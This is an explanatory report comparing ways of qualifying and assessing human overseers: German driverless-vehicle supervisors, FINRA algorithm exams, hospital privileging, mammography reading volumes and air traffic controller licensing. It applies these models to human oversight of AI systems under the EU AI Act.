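California doesn't require reviewers to pass an exam or hold a certificate, and the business is the first to judge whether its own reviewer qualifies. It has a reason to be lenient, since enough human involvement frees it from the duties to notify people and offer an opt-out. A regulator who doubted the business's judgement would need records of what the reviewer looked at and how often they changed the outcome.

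### Germany: the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle

German law names specific qualifications for overseers. Since 2021 it has allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes if a "technical supervisor" is available. When the vehicle meets a situation it can't resolve, it proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor can also deactivate the vehicle, and must contact the passengers if it has stopped for safety, but doesn't steer or continuously watch the road.

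A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have a driving licence for the class of vehicle they supervise, training on the system, and a technical qualification in a relevant field, such as a degree in vehicle engineering.

An inspector can check these requirements from documents, and each has a plausible link to the job. Training on the particular system probably has the closest link, because it can cover the situations in which that vehicle tends to need help. The case for requiring an engineering degree is weaker. A degree should help someone understand a sensor fault, but deciding whether it is safe to pass a lorry seems to depend more on judgement about traffic. The requirement also excludes people who might be very good at the task, such as experienced bus drivers without a technical qualification.

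Since December 2025, a separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving, in which a person in a control centre steers a vehicle on public roads, and it sets requirements for that person. A remote driver has to react continuously, as in an ordinary car, while a technical supervisor may wait a long time and then have to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly. "Remote operator" can mean either job, so a rule that used the term without defining the task would leave an examiner unsure what to test.

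### FINRA: an exam for people behind trading algorithms

Since January 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms, has required certain people who work on share-trading algorithms to pass an exam and register as securities traders. This applies to those primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm, and to those who supervise or direct that work from day to day. A junior programmer who writes part of the code under someone else's direction doesn't normally need to register.

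Candidates take the Series 57 exam, which has 50 scored multiple-choice questions on trading and matters such as record-keeping and trade reporting. They must also pass a general exam on the securities industry. Registered people must complete regular continuing education, and the qualification generally lapses if they leave the industry for two years.

Unlike the AI Act, FINRA's approach specifies which roles need a qualified person, and anyone can check whether that person passed the exam. The exam also addresses the danger that a programmer who doesn't know the rules against market manipulation will build an algorithm that breaks them thousands of times an hour.

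The Series 57 exam tests knowledge. The questions are the same whichever algorithm candidates work on, and candidates don't have to show that they can find a fault in one. Someone could pass and still fail to notice that a new version had begun to send duplicate orders. The German rules have a similar gap, since a degree and a driving licence don't show how well a supervisor judges a proposed manoeuvre. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, must show that they can do the job at the unit where they will work.

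### Checklists or performance tests

The AI Act will need some method of checking compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI, whether they have received adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. At the other, researchers have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions correctly.

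Checklists are familiar and easy to use, but an organisation can meet every requirement on one without its overseers catching any problems. Making the list longer doesn't solve this. Langer and colleagues point out that one could keep adding requirements forever, from the overseer's skills to the maximum length of a shift, and that each could be more or less specific.

Performance tests measure whether people can do the job of overseeing, but they require staff who can design and interpret experiments, which few small companies have. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after the system or the staff change. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. If the recruiter's job includes stopping unfair rankings, the examiner must first choose among definitions of fairness that cannot all be satisfied at once.

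Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. After something has gone wrong, a company could defend whatever it did as the best available option. A more cautious company might put off using a helpful system because it can't tell what the law requires.

They suggest combining the methods, for example by running a performance test when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but it could miss the worst cases, because a company with a training record, a named overseer and a working stop button clearly passes the checklist even if the overseer approves everything. It seems better to base the decision to test on the possible harm. A hiring tool that can reject thousands of people would then require a performance test even with a perfect checklist result, while a tool that sorts internal emails might never need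 one.

The costs may also be lower than the contrast suggests. If the provider of a hiring tool builds a forced error mode once, as AESIA recommends, hundreds of employers can use it. Each employer would still have to run the test under its own workload, and the provider might plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. Even so, an employer would learn more from an hour of testing than from adding another item to a checklist.

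### What a commercial certificate attests

While regulators work on these questions, companies can already pay for their staff to earn credentials. The IAPP offers a professional certification called Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, which is not a licence. Candidates take a multiple-choice exam on subjects such as AI law, risk management and the governance of AI systems, and holders must renew the certification every two years.

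The exam could provide useful evidence about a compliance officer, whose job includes knowing which rules apply. It would reveal less about the recruiter or the payment reviewer. It can't cover the weaknesses of every AI system on the market, and it doesn't require candidates to check a long queue of outputs that are nearly all correct.

A course certificate usually shows even less. Suppose the payment reviewer takes a half-day online course in human oversight of AI, passes a ten-question quiz and receives a certificate. If the course is run honestly, the certificate shows that someone using the reviewer's account finished the material on a certain date and could answer questions about it shortly afterwards. The certificate would satisfy the checklist items on training and on awareness of overtrust, and it would be reasonable evidence that the payment company had supported AI literacy under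 Article 4.

But the course provider has never seen the company's agent, so it can't tell whether the reviewer would spot a duplicate invoice in that agent's queue, how many valid payments they would hold up, or whether the "stop" button works. An employer that wants to know has to add its own test, using the kinds of errors its agent makes and the time limit of a normal working day.

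## How hospitals grant doctors permission for specific procedures

Each American hospital grants doctors privileges to perform specific procedures there, watches their first cases closely, and keeps reviewing their work afterwards. Hospitals do this because a state licence doesn't establish a doctor's competence at a specific procedure or give permission to perform it in a particular hospital (Olszyk, 2024, *Hospital Credentialing for the CMO*).

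Hospitals once asked doctors for much less, typically a licence and a letter of introduction. Lawsuits made them more careful. In a 1965 case, a doctor had put too tight a cast on a college football player's broken leg, and the player lost the leg below the knee. The ruling established that the hospital itself could be liable, which gave hospitals a financial reason to check how good their doctors were.

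### From application to decision

Hospital staff first verify the applicant's licence and training directly with the licensing board and the training programme, because applicants can forge documents or leave things out. Olszyk describes a patient who died under the care of "Dr. Michelle LaBella", who turned out to be a fugitive with no medical qualifications. Staff also search the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions.

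The applicant then requests a defined set of privileges. Some hospitals use "laundry lists", with a separate entry for every procedure. Others group the ordinary work of a specialty into "core privileges" and list unusual or riskier procedures separately. Olszyk prefers core privileges because they take less administration, but a surgeon may receive permission for an operation they last did as a trainee, simply because it belongs to the core.

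Credentialing Resource Center's *Write-in privilege requests* recommends removing blank lines and the word "other" from request forms. Doctors who want to do something that isn't on the form must name it and provide evidence that they meet the criteria for it. A hospital that followed this advice would have to set the criteria for a new procedure before judging anyone's request to perform it.

Next, doctors on the hospital's staff compare the application with the criteria, consult peers who know the applicant's work, and make a recommendation. The hospital's governing body makes the final decision. For example, one item on an Ohio State University trustees' committee agenda covered appointments, recommendations on initial evaluations, and requests for special privileges at several facilities (Ohio State University, 2026). Trustees who act on so many cases at once must rely heavily on the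 doctors' review.

Hospitals can verify doctors' credentials jointly and still approve privileges separately, as Stanford Children's Health and its sister hospitals do. A doctor's degree is the same at every hospital, but a particular hospital may not have an intensive care unit for patients who deteriorate after an operation.

### The first cases and the years after

After the governing body approves a privilege, the doctor begins a closely watched initial period called a focused professional practice evaluation. A colleague might observe operations or read patients' records afterwards. According to UPMC (2025), a hospital system in Pennsylvania, the Joint Commission requires this evaluation for all initially granted privileges. Even a surgeon with 20 years' experience who has just moved from another hospital must go through it.

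Hospitals also use focused evaluations when a doctor's existing work raises concerns. Lawyers in Lafayette, a law firm's website, urges hospitals to clearly distinguish these "for cause" evaluations from the routine ones for new privileges, which any new doctor can expect. The two share a name, but a "for cause" evaluation may threaten a doctor's career.

After the first period, the hospital continues with ongoing professional practice evaluation. It collects data on each doctor's work at set intervals and uses them to decide whether to renew, limit or withdraw privileges. With good data, the hospital should notice a decline in a doctor's performance before the renewal date.

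The Joint Commission has recently cut its requirements for hospitals from 1,551 to 774, according to *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026). Both evaluations remain, under new numbers, in the Joint Commission's *Updated Accreditation Manual* (2025), which describes its expectations for privileging as unchanged.

### A new privilege for video visits

Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago made telemedicine a separate privilege. Its doctors already had permission to treat children in person, but examining a child through a camera takes some different skills. Schinasi, An-Grogan and colleagues (2021) describe in *One-Size-Fits All* how the hospital granted the privilege before and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

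Before the pandemic, clinicians had to complete a course of small-group work, online material and simulated visits, which the hospital adapted to their role and specialty. When COVID-19 arrived, hundreds of clinicians needed the privilege at once, so the hospital cut the course to a one-hour session on topics such as the law, physical examination by video and what to do when the technology fails. It trained 1,070 people in 12 weeks, 791 of them in the first four.

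The hospital gave 595 of them "disaster" telemedicine privileges, which took effect immediately and lasted 120 days. Under its usual process, a clinician who obtains the telemedicine privilege undergoes a focused evaluation, in which the division head or medical director reviews a set number of their video visits. If the visits are satisfactory, the clinician's department takes responsibility for ongoing evaluation.

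The hospital had to let people start with little training, but it limited the permission to one kind of work and gave it an early expiry date. When the payment company replaces its AI agent, it could similarly give its reviewers a 120-day permission for the new version and have a senior colleague recheck each reviewer's first 50 decisions.

Schinasi and colleagues describe the programme but don't test whether it worked. They don't report how many visits each clinician's evaluation covered or how many clinicians did badly. Clinicians get only an hour of training beforehand, so the system depends on how carefully the division head reviews their first visits.

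### Where hospitals fall short

In 2025, the Joint Commission's inspectors made 1,638 findings about medical staff in 973 of 2,076 hospital inspections. According to Vargas, the common problems were that some doctors did procedures for which they had no privilege, some hospitals had not defined their criteria for a privilege, and others ran ongoing evaluations only every two years when their own policies required them twice a year.

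Many hospitals also collected the wrong data. They judged anaesthetists, psychiatrists and radiologists on the same general measures, such as whether they completed records on time and how long their patients stayed in hospital. These measures can't be used to tell whether a radiologist misses tumours.

Other hospitals relied on a department chief's opinion or a checklist, without objective data. A chief who works with a doctor every day may notice things that statistics miss, but a chief may also like the doctor, depend on them or rarely see them work.

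### Exam scores, supervisors' ratings and patient deaths

In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of judging new doctors: their scores on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam and the ratings their supervisors gave them at the end of training. The study covered 6,898 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in the care of hospital patients) who finished training between 2016 and 2018. It included 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people.

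The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital, so that working at a better hospital wouldn't make a doctor look better. They also adjusted for patients' characteristics, doctors' years of experience and the year of treatment.

About 3.5% of patients died within seven days of admission. This rate was 8.0% lower (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%) for patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the exam than for those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter, or roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Readmissions within seven days were 9.3% lower. The 30-day death rate was only 3.5% lower, and exam scores had no clear link with 30-day readmissions or length of stay.

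Supervisors' ratings had no clear link with any of these outcomes, and neither did the rating for medical knowledge alone, which is supposed to measure much the same thing as the exam. Patients of highly rated doctors died slightly more often than those of low-rated ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The interval ran from 5.2% fewer deaths to 10.6% more, so the study doesn't rule out a small benefit from choosing highly rated doctors. Its evidence for exam scores is stronger than its evidence against ratings.

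ABIM also offers certified doctors a newer test, the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment (LKA). Doctors receive up to 30 open-book questions every three months for five years and get feedback after each answer. ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) summarises a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 hospital stays. This study also compared doctors in the same hospital. Seven-day deaths were 8% lower among patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter than among patients of those in the bottom quarter, or 4.1 fewer per 1,000 stays. Readmissions were 5% lower.

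The patients in that study received their care in the two years before the doctors took the test, so the test can't have caused the better results. The study also doesn't directly show that a score predicts how well a doctor will perform later. That is still plausible, because a doctor's knowledge probably changes slowly.

A third study looked at 7,089 doctors who see patients outside hospital. ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) reports that 28.6% of the top scorers' patients received at least one of 25 low-value tests or treatments, compared with 31% of the bottom scorers'. The difference is modest, and even the top scorers ordered many such services.

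### What the exam studies can't settle

ABIM sets the tests, so it benefits from evidence that they matter, and several of the researchers have ties to it. *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning* (Gray, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists Gray, Vandergrift and their coauthor Lipner as ABIM staff. Landon, a Harvard professor and another coauthor, has received consulting fees from ABIM. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but a study by researchers with no connection to ABIM would be reassuring.

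The board's publicity also overstates the evidence. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) quotes Landon saying the exams measure knowledge that "directly translates into improved outcomes for patients". The studies were observational, and nobody assigned patients to doctors at random. High scorers may be more conscientious, come from better training programmes or work on different shifts with healthier patients. The researchers adjusted for some differences but couldn't adjust for those they hadn't measured.

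A hospital choosing between two applicants needs only an exam score that predicts their results, even if conscientiousness causes both the high scores and the good results. But if the hospital pays for exam coaching, patients will benefit only if the knowledge itself improves their care. Otherwise, coaching will raise scores without lowering the death rate.

The studies are evidence against dismissing written exams for AI oversight altogether. But the ABIM exam covers knowledge that hospitalists use every day, and a general exam on AI law is much further from a payment reviewer's work. The studies also compare high scorers with low scorers, so they don't show where to set a pass mark.

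The meaning of an exam score may also depend on who took the exam. Nica, Istrate and Povoa note in *Passing is not entrusting* (2026) that language models now pass medical exams but can't come to the bedside at 3 a.m. to treat a patient in shock. A person who passes has usually also spent years on hospital wards, and some of the exam's value may come from that experience. A good score on an AI oversight exam would probably be worth less if people began to take it after a weekend of memorising answers.

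### Minimum case volumes for mammogram readers

Some permissions depend on how many cases a person has handled. The US rules for doctors who read mammograms, in eCFR's *Quality standards*, require a state licence, 60 hours of education in mammography, and either certification in a suitable specialty or three months of formal training. Doctors must also have read at least 240 mammograms under direct supervision, normally in the six months before they qualify.

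To stay qualified, a reader must read 960 mammograms every 24 months and complete about 15 hours of continuing education every three years. Those who read fewer mammograms must make up the shortfall under supervision, up to a maximum of 240, in the six months before they resume working alone.

The mammography rules require cases and hours partly because regulators had no good test of competence. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed requirements in the Federal Register (1996), it acknowledged that there was no national standard or continuing competency test for reading mammograms. Inspectors can easily check case counts, and a doctor who rarely reads mammograms may well be out of practice.

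However, a count doesn't measure how well someone did the work. Under such a rule, the payment reviewer could keep their permission by approving 960 proposals unread. Even if they read every proposal carefully, they would get little practice at finding faults, since only about five would be faulty. People also learn less from practice when nobody tells them what they missed.

Before independently reading images from a new type of mammography system, a doctor needs eight hours of training in it, regardless of how many mammograms they have read. This rule for new technology would suit reviewers of AI agents better, since their company may replace the agent they oversee.

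### Judging people who do few cases

Low volumes also make it hard to judge how good someone is. Suppose a competent surgeon has complications in 5% of operations of a certain kind, a weaker one has them in 10%, and each does ten of these operations a year. The competent surgeon has a 60% chance of a year without complications, and the weaker one has a 35% chance. The hospital therefore learns little from a clean year about which of the two it employs, and not much more from a single complication.

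When a surgeon does few operations at a hospital, the hospital can ask for results from another hospital where the surgeon does more, or have a colleague examine every case in detail. A reviewer who watches a whole operation can see hesitation or poor technique even when the patient recovers well. Both methods take work, and Vargas reports that some hospitals failed to obtain the alternative data that their own policies required for doctors with few cases.

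Rare faults cause the same problem even when an overseer has a full workload. If a payment reviewer sees five faulty proposals in two years, a reviewer who normally catches 90% of faults still has a 41% chance of missing at least one. A reviewer who catches only 60% has about a one in three chance of stopping four or five of them, so the company could easily promote the wrong person.

### When a review becomes a weapon

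Doctors sometimes complain that hospitals use reviews as punishment. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* (Moore, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 152 surgeons. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 64% considered the process unfair, 62% reported inconsistent treatment and 57% said they avoided complex cases. Only about 6% rated the process effective. One respondent wrote, "Chair targets enemies", and another claimed that nobody reports the surgeons who bring in the most revenue.

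These percentages don't measure how common such abuse is. The researchers recruited surgeons through one investigator's personal email archive, LinkedIn and a WhatsApp group whose members mostly practised outside the United States, and respondents could pass the survey link on. More than half of respondents were neurosurgeons, and 81% had been the subject of a report. Moore and colleagues admit that surgeons who felt targeted may have been more likely to answer.

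The survey also combined focused evaluation with anonymous reporting by colleagues, so it is often unclear which one the surgeons were criticising. Moore and colleagues conclude that the two systems cause "a net decline in patient care and safety", but they collected opinions and did not measure patient outcomes. The survey is reasonable evidence that some surgeons have had bad experiences, and fear of a review could plausibly make a surgeon turn away a risky patient.

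Hospitals can also be too lenient. Christopher Duntsch, a Texas neurosurgeon now serving a life sentence, maimed several patients, and others died. Olszyk writes that several hospitals let him continue despite clear signs of incompetence, and that they often passed him on to other institutions without properly investigating or reporting what he had done.

The American Medical Association (2024) holds as policy that doctors have a right to fair evaluation by unbiased peers in the same specialty, and to due process before a hospital restricts their privileges. Unbiased evaluation may be hard to arrange in a small hospital, where the only other surgeon in a specialty could be the doctor's friend or competitor.

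Stanford's children's hospital stopped using the same process to learn from cases and to judge individual doctors. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* (Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) reports that under the old system, doctors blamed other specialties but were reluctant to blame colleagues in their own. Committees now review cases to find faults in how the hospital works, without attributing them to individuals. If a case raises doubts about one doctor, a separate group looks into them.

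Each year, the committees review about 207 cases, and the hospital holds about ten separate reviews of individual doctors, roughly three on competence and seven on behaviour. (The paper gives the share of individual reviews as 0.5%, but ten out of 217 is 4.6%.) In a survey, people who took part in the committees rated the new process 4.2 out of 5 for being non-punitive, but doctors under individual review might have answered differently. Sandborg and colleagues don't show whether the hospital became better at finding weak doctors.

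A company could misuse reviews of its AI overseers too. If the payment reviewer annoyed a manager by stopping too many proposals, the manager could order a "focused evaluation" and look for mistakes until some turned up. This would be harder if the company set the triggers in advance, such as two missed test invoices in a month, and had someone outside the manager's department do the review.

### A privilege for working with AI

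There seems to be no public example yet of a hospital that grants a separate privilege for using or supervising AI, but hospitals and professional bodies are discussing several steps toward one. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, which develops guidance on medical AI, have recommended training that fits each person's role (*New guidance on responsible use of AI*, 2026), though the recommendation is non-binding (Fenwick, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*).

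American Medical Association policy, reprinted in Gold's *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026), says that a "qualified human" should be able to intervene in clinical decisions that AI influences. It defines this person as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. This should exclude people who can't tell whether the output makes sense. But doctors who can do the work alone may still follow bad AI advice, and those who rely on AI for years may lose some of their own skill. The definition doesn't require anyone to check for either problem.

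Gold's resolution, from April 2026, proposes that hospital doctors meet regularly, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review every patient whose care involved an AI recommendation. This resembles ongoing evaluation, but for the combined work of doctors and AI. The reviews could reveal a pattern of errors that no single doctor would notice. Reviewing every case could become unmanageable in a hospital that uses AI for most patients, in which case the doctors would need to review a sample.

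Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, come closest to proposing a hospital privilege for using AI. Writing for a society of American surgeons, they suggest that hospitals consider requiring credentials for specific AI tools. A surgeon would have to understand a tool's limits, recognise possible bias, interpret the output correctly and know when to override it. They argue that experience with such a tool depends less on repeated practice than on certified training in how it fails.

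That may underrate practice. A surgeon could learn a list of known failures in an afternoon and still not recognise one during an operation, when the image is blurred and the AI labels the wrong duct. Hashimoto and colleagues also call certification an objective, yes-or-no confirmation of competence, but that would require a much better test than any they describe.

Hospitals could probably fit an AI privilege into their existing process, as Lurie did with telemedicine. The focused evaluation would be the difficult part. If an AI tool is wrong in one of every 50 cases, a review of a surgeon's first 20 cases has about a one in three chance of including an error. To see how the surgeon responds to wrong advice, the hospital would need simulated cases with forced errors, like those Spain's AI agency recommends.

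## How air traffic controllers are licensed and kept current

New air traffic controllers direct real aircraft with an instructor beside them, often for more than a year, and may work alone only after passing an assessment in the place where they will do the job. Hospitals instead check a doctor's past first and watch the doctor's work afterwards. Controllers' permission to work alone covers only the place where they were assessed, and they lose it if they stop using it.

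### A European licence in three layers

The EU's rules for air traffic controllers, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), distinguish between permission to train, competence in a type of service, and permission to work at a particular unit, such as one airport's tower.

| Layer | Rule | What it allows | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student licence | ATCO.B.001 | Directing live traffic under an instructor's supervision | After more than a year's break, the holder needs a new assessment before continuing |
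| Rating | ATCO.B.010 | One type of service | After four years without use, the holder needs a new assessment before on-the-job training |
| Unit endorsement | ATCO.B.020 | Particular sectors (blocks of airspace) or working positions at one unit | Three years at most, then renewal |

Under EASA's *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence*, students must be at least 18, hold a medical certificate, and have completed initial training in the previous 12 months. They must also speak English well enough to sort out misunderstandings by radio, and speak the local language if the country requires it.

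There are five ratings. Aerodrome control covers aircraft at an airport, approach control covers those arriving or departing, and area control mostly covers those cruising between airports. Approach and area control each have two ratings, one for work with surveillance equipment such as radar and one for work without it.

Students receive a full licence only when they complete the course for their first unit endorsement. These endorsements can be narrow. For controllers in a "remote tower", who watch airports through cameras, EASA advises a separate endorsement for each airport, even if they direct traffic at all of them from the same building.

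### Training and assessment at the unit

EASA's *ATCO.D.045 Composition of unit training* requires unit training to cover local procedures, specific tasks, emergencies and human factors such as fatigue. Trainees practise emergencies mainly on simulators. They then direct live traffic while an instructor supervises.

Trainees must pass theory examinations with at least 75% of the marks (ATCO.D.055). At the end of on-the-job training, an assessor sits with them and watches them handle ordinary traffic (ATCO.D.070). If the assessor also needs to know how a trainee would handle snow clearing but the weather is fine, the assessor can use a simulator session or an oral examination.

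EASA's guidance says multiple-choice questions can test knowledge but are "not appropriate for determining what a controller would do" in a particular situation. It therefore recommends combining written exams with oral ones, in which examiners describe a scenario and ask the trainee what they would do and why. The American exam for people who build trading algorithms uses only multiple-choice questions.

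### Hours, refreshers and regular assessment

Each organisation that provides air traffic control must write a "unit competence scheme" and have a public authority approve it. Under ATCO.B.025, the scheme sets out how controllers keep their endorsements:

- They may not go more than 90 calendar days without using the endorsement.
- They must work a minimum number of hours over a preceding period of up to 12 months.
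- They must complete refresher training.
- They must pass an assessment of their competence, normally in the three months before the endorsement expires.

The EU leaves each provider to set the minimum number of hours for the unit. This minimum should be the same for everyone there with the same endorsement. Instructors may count time spent teaching for up to half of their hours.

Like American mammogram readers, controllers must handle a minimum amount of work, but they must also show that they still do it well. Assessors should judge their practical skills in live traffic and use simulators to test how they handle emergencies. If an endorsement lasts more than 12 months, the provider should also monitor controllers' competence in other ways. Controllers who fail an assessment should stop using the endorsement until they pass, and those whose endorsement expires must complete the unit course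 again.

The scheme must also include an appeal process, and EASA's guidance says the provider should keep assessment results confidential. Every controller at a unit knows an assessment is coming, so it is harder for a manager to use one as a punishment. Some surgeons say assessments are used that way in hospitals.

The European Commission is changing these rules. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2143* (2025) introduces "competency-based" training, mostly from January 2029. Assessors will have to judge controllers against defined behaviours and standards. The Commission defines a competency as something "used to reliably predict successful performance on the job". Whether the chosen behaviours do predict performance is an empirical question.

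### The duty to step back

A controller who has passed every assessment can still be temporarily unfit to work. Under ATCO.A.015 in EASA's *Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015), controllers who doubt that they can work safely must stop and tell their employer immediately. EASA calls this "provisional inability". Grounds for it include fatigue, stress, illness, injury, psychoactive substances and failure to meet the unit's competence requirements. The employer can also declare a controller temporarily unable to work.

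EASA's guidance limits provisional inability for health reasons to a short period, generally until the next shift and no longer than seven days. This gives the controller time to see a specialist doctor.

The rule sensibly addresses what Sterz and colleagues call a lack of self-control, since no examination can predict how well someone will sleep next month. But tired people can misjudge how tired they are, and they may not report it if doing so would cost them money or leave colleagues short-handed. EASA requires employers to have objective and non-discriminatory procedures for these cases. A payment company with a similar rule would need a second reviewer to take over the queue, and it couldn't cut the first reviewer's bonus for stepping back.

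### Qualifying again after a move

A controller who moves to another unit must earn a new endorsement there, even with the right rating and 20 years' experience. The new unit has different runways, routes and local agreements. EASA allows a shorter course for people who already hold the same rating elsewhere, but they still have to pass the assessment at the new unit.

American controllers also have to requalify when they transfer. In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), the National Academies report that about 700 controllers transfer each year. They take about a year and a half on average to certify again, and some don't succeed. Among those who moved from a simpler airport facility to a more complex one, the first certification took an average of 1.4 years and the second took 1.6.

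Experienced controllers therefore don't necessarily requalify quickly, though these controllers were also moving to harder work. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports about 11,000 fully certified controllers and another 1,000 previously certified controllers who were retraining after a move. At the facility that handles approaches to Chicago's airports, 42 of the 118 controllers were retraining after a move in September 2025.

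### From application to certification in the United States

Most American applicants have no experience in air traffic control. They take an aptitude test, pass medical and security checks, and attend the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City for a few months. Training there starts with a 19-day classroom course. Students who score at least 70% on the final test take a longer course with simulations, where they again need 70% to pass. The FAA then sends those who pass to a facility, where they train on one position at a time and become fully certified when they have qualified on all of them.

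The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed applications from fiscal years 2017 to 2022 (each ending in September) through this process. The counts below come from its *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025).

| Step | Number | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 106,533 | – |
| Took the aptitude test | 32,615 | 31% |
| Received a tentative offer | 9,107 | 28% |
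| Accepted it | 8,442 | 93% |
| Passed medical and security checks | 4,619 | 55% |
| Started at the academy | 3,964 | 86% |
| Completed the academy | 2,610 | 66% |
| Certified or still training at a facility | 2,258 | 87% |

In *While Thousands Applied to Become Air Traffic Controllers, There's Still a Shortage* (2026), GAO summarises this as about 2% of applicants completing the process. The 2% includes trainees who had not yet certified and might still fail. It also counts applications rather than people, and some people applied more than once. Over half of all the applications came from a recruitment drive in 2022, and the share rises to 3.4% if that year is excluded.

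More than two-thirds of applications ended without an aptitude test, so the 2% figure is a poor measure of how difficult the job is. A better measure is the share of people who started at the academy but had left by 2024, which was 43%.

Becoming fully certified takes two to six years from application, according to GAO, but not all of that time is training. Some applicants need a further psychological evaluation, which in recent years has taken more than two years on average. About 14% of people who had passed every check and received a final offer turned it down. FAA officials and industry groups told GAO that some may have found other work or become unable to relocate.

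### Why so many trainees fail

The National Academies report that 7% of people hired in fiscal year 2010 failed at the academy. The rate reached 41% for those hired in 2017 and was 26% for 2024. Lynch's *U.S. DOT Watchdog Launches Probe into Controller Training* cites the Transportation Department's inspector general for a higher 2024 rate, above 30%. The National Academies appear to include experienced controllers who skip the academy in their count of people hired, which would explain much of the difference.

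A high failure rate might mean that the academy has demanding standards, that the FAA selects the wrong people, or that it teaches them badly. The inspector general points to a shortage of qualified instructors and an outdated curriculum. A change in applicants' ability alone seems unlikely to have raised failures from 7% to 41% in seven years.

The FAA also assigns new hires at random either to airport facilities or to the centres that direct aircraft at cruising altitude, partly to stop trainees from competing for the centres, which pay more. The National Academies recommend that the FAA consider delaying the assignment until its academy can judge which work suits each trainee.

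The time it takes to certify varies widely with the complexity of the facility, which the FAA grades from level 4 to level 12. People hired in 2019 took an average of 1.6 years to certify at level 4 and 4.3 years at level 12. Among academy-trained hires from that year, 46% of those assigned to centres had certified, compared with 55% at airport facilities. The pandemic probably delayed many of the 2019 hires, because on-the-job training stopped or slowed at many facilities in 2020.

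Staffing varies just as widely. In September 2025, Houston's main airport tower had all 34 certified controllers it needed, while Teterboro, near New York, had 16 of 28. The FAA fills gaps with mandatory overtime, which cost $259 million in fiscal 2025. The agency acknowledges that chronic overtime leads to fatigue and burnout. A busy, understaffed facility also has fewer certified controllers available to instruct trainees, which can prolong the shortage.

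### Does the aptitude test predict success?

The FAA's current test, the Air Traffic Skills Assessment, measures abilities such as memory, planning and spatial reasoning. A consulting firm validated it by giving a pilot version to 1,380 working controllers and comparing their scores with supervisors' assessments. The FAA also compared the scores of 620 academy students with their final exam results. But the National Academies reported that nobody had evaluated whether the people selected with the test go on to succeed as controllers.

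Data on the previous test, AT-SAT, are more direct. *The Validity of the Air Traffic Selection and Training (AT-SAT) Test Battery* (Broach, Byrne and colleagues, 2013) found a correlation of 0.127 between the scores of 1,950 people the FAA had hired and whether they later certified. The correlation rose to 0.188 after a correction for range restriction.

Range restriction occurs when researchers can observe only the people a test has already selected. Height helps in basketball, for example, but it poorly predicts which professional will score the most points, because nearly all professionals are tall. A study of professionals alone would therefore underestimate how much height matters among people in general. Similarly, the FAA never finds out how most low scorers would have done as controllers.

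A common correction uses the measured correlation, *r*, and the ratio *u* between the spread (standard deviation) of scores among all applicants and the spread among those hired:

corrected correlation = *r* × *u* ÷ √(1 + *r*² × (*u*² − 1))

If scores vary one and a half times as much among applicants as among those hired, correcting for the difference raises a measured correlation of 0.127 to about 0.19, close to the figure Broach and colleagues report. The correction assumes that the relationship between scores and success is the same below the cut-off as above it, which the FAA can't check without hiring people who failed the test.

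Even the corrected correlation is weak. Suppose half of all applicants would certify if they got the chance. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 58% of the higher-scoring half would certify, compared with 42% of the lower-scoring half. That difference is useful to an agency choosing among thousands of applicants, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about each person.

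The relationship appears much stronger in GAO's data on the current test, partly because much of the gap between higher and lower scorers arose before training began. Among people who received a tentative offer, 29% of those who scored at least 85 had certified or were still in training, compared with 9% of those who scored from 80 to just under 85. The right-hand column below includes only people who started at the academy.

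| Aptitude score | Share of people with an offer who certified or were still training | Share of academy starters who certified or were still training |
|---|---|---|
| 70–79.9 | 8% | 39% |
| 80–84.9 | 9% | 45% |
| 85–89.9 | 26% | 56% |
| 90–94.9 | 29% | 56% |
| 95–99.9 | 32% | 61% |
| 100 | 33% | 64% |

Low scorers were much more likely to drop out during the medical and security checks, or between those checks and the academy. Aptitude for directing aircraft seems unlikely to cause this. The difference among academy starters is smaller but still in the expected direction. Range restriction affects these figures too. Only 46 of the 10,228 test-takers who scored between 70 and 79.9 started at the academy, so the 39% in the top row is based on very few people.

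Certification is also an imperfect measure of ability, because a strong trainee may fail at a complex centre while a weaker one certifies at a quiet tower. This tends to reduce the correlation between certification and any test score. These studies do not show whether high scorers make fewer mistakes once certified.

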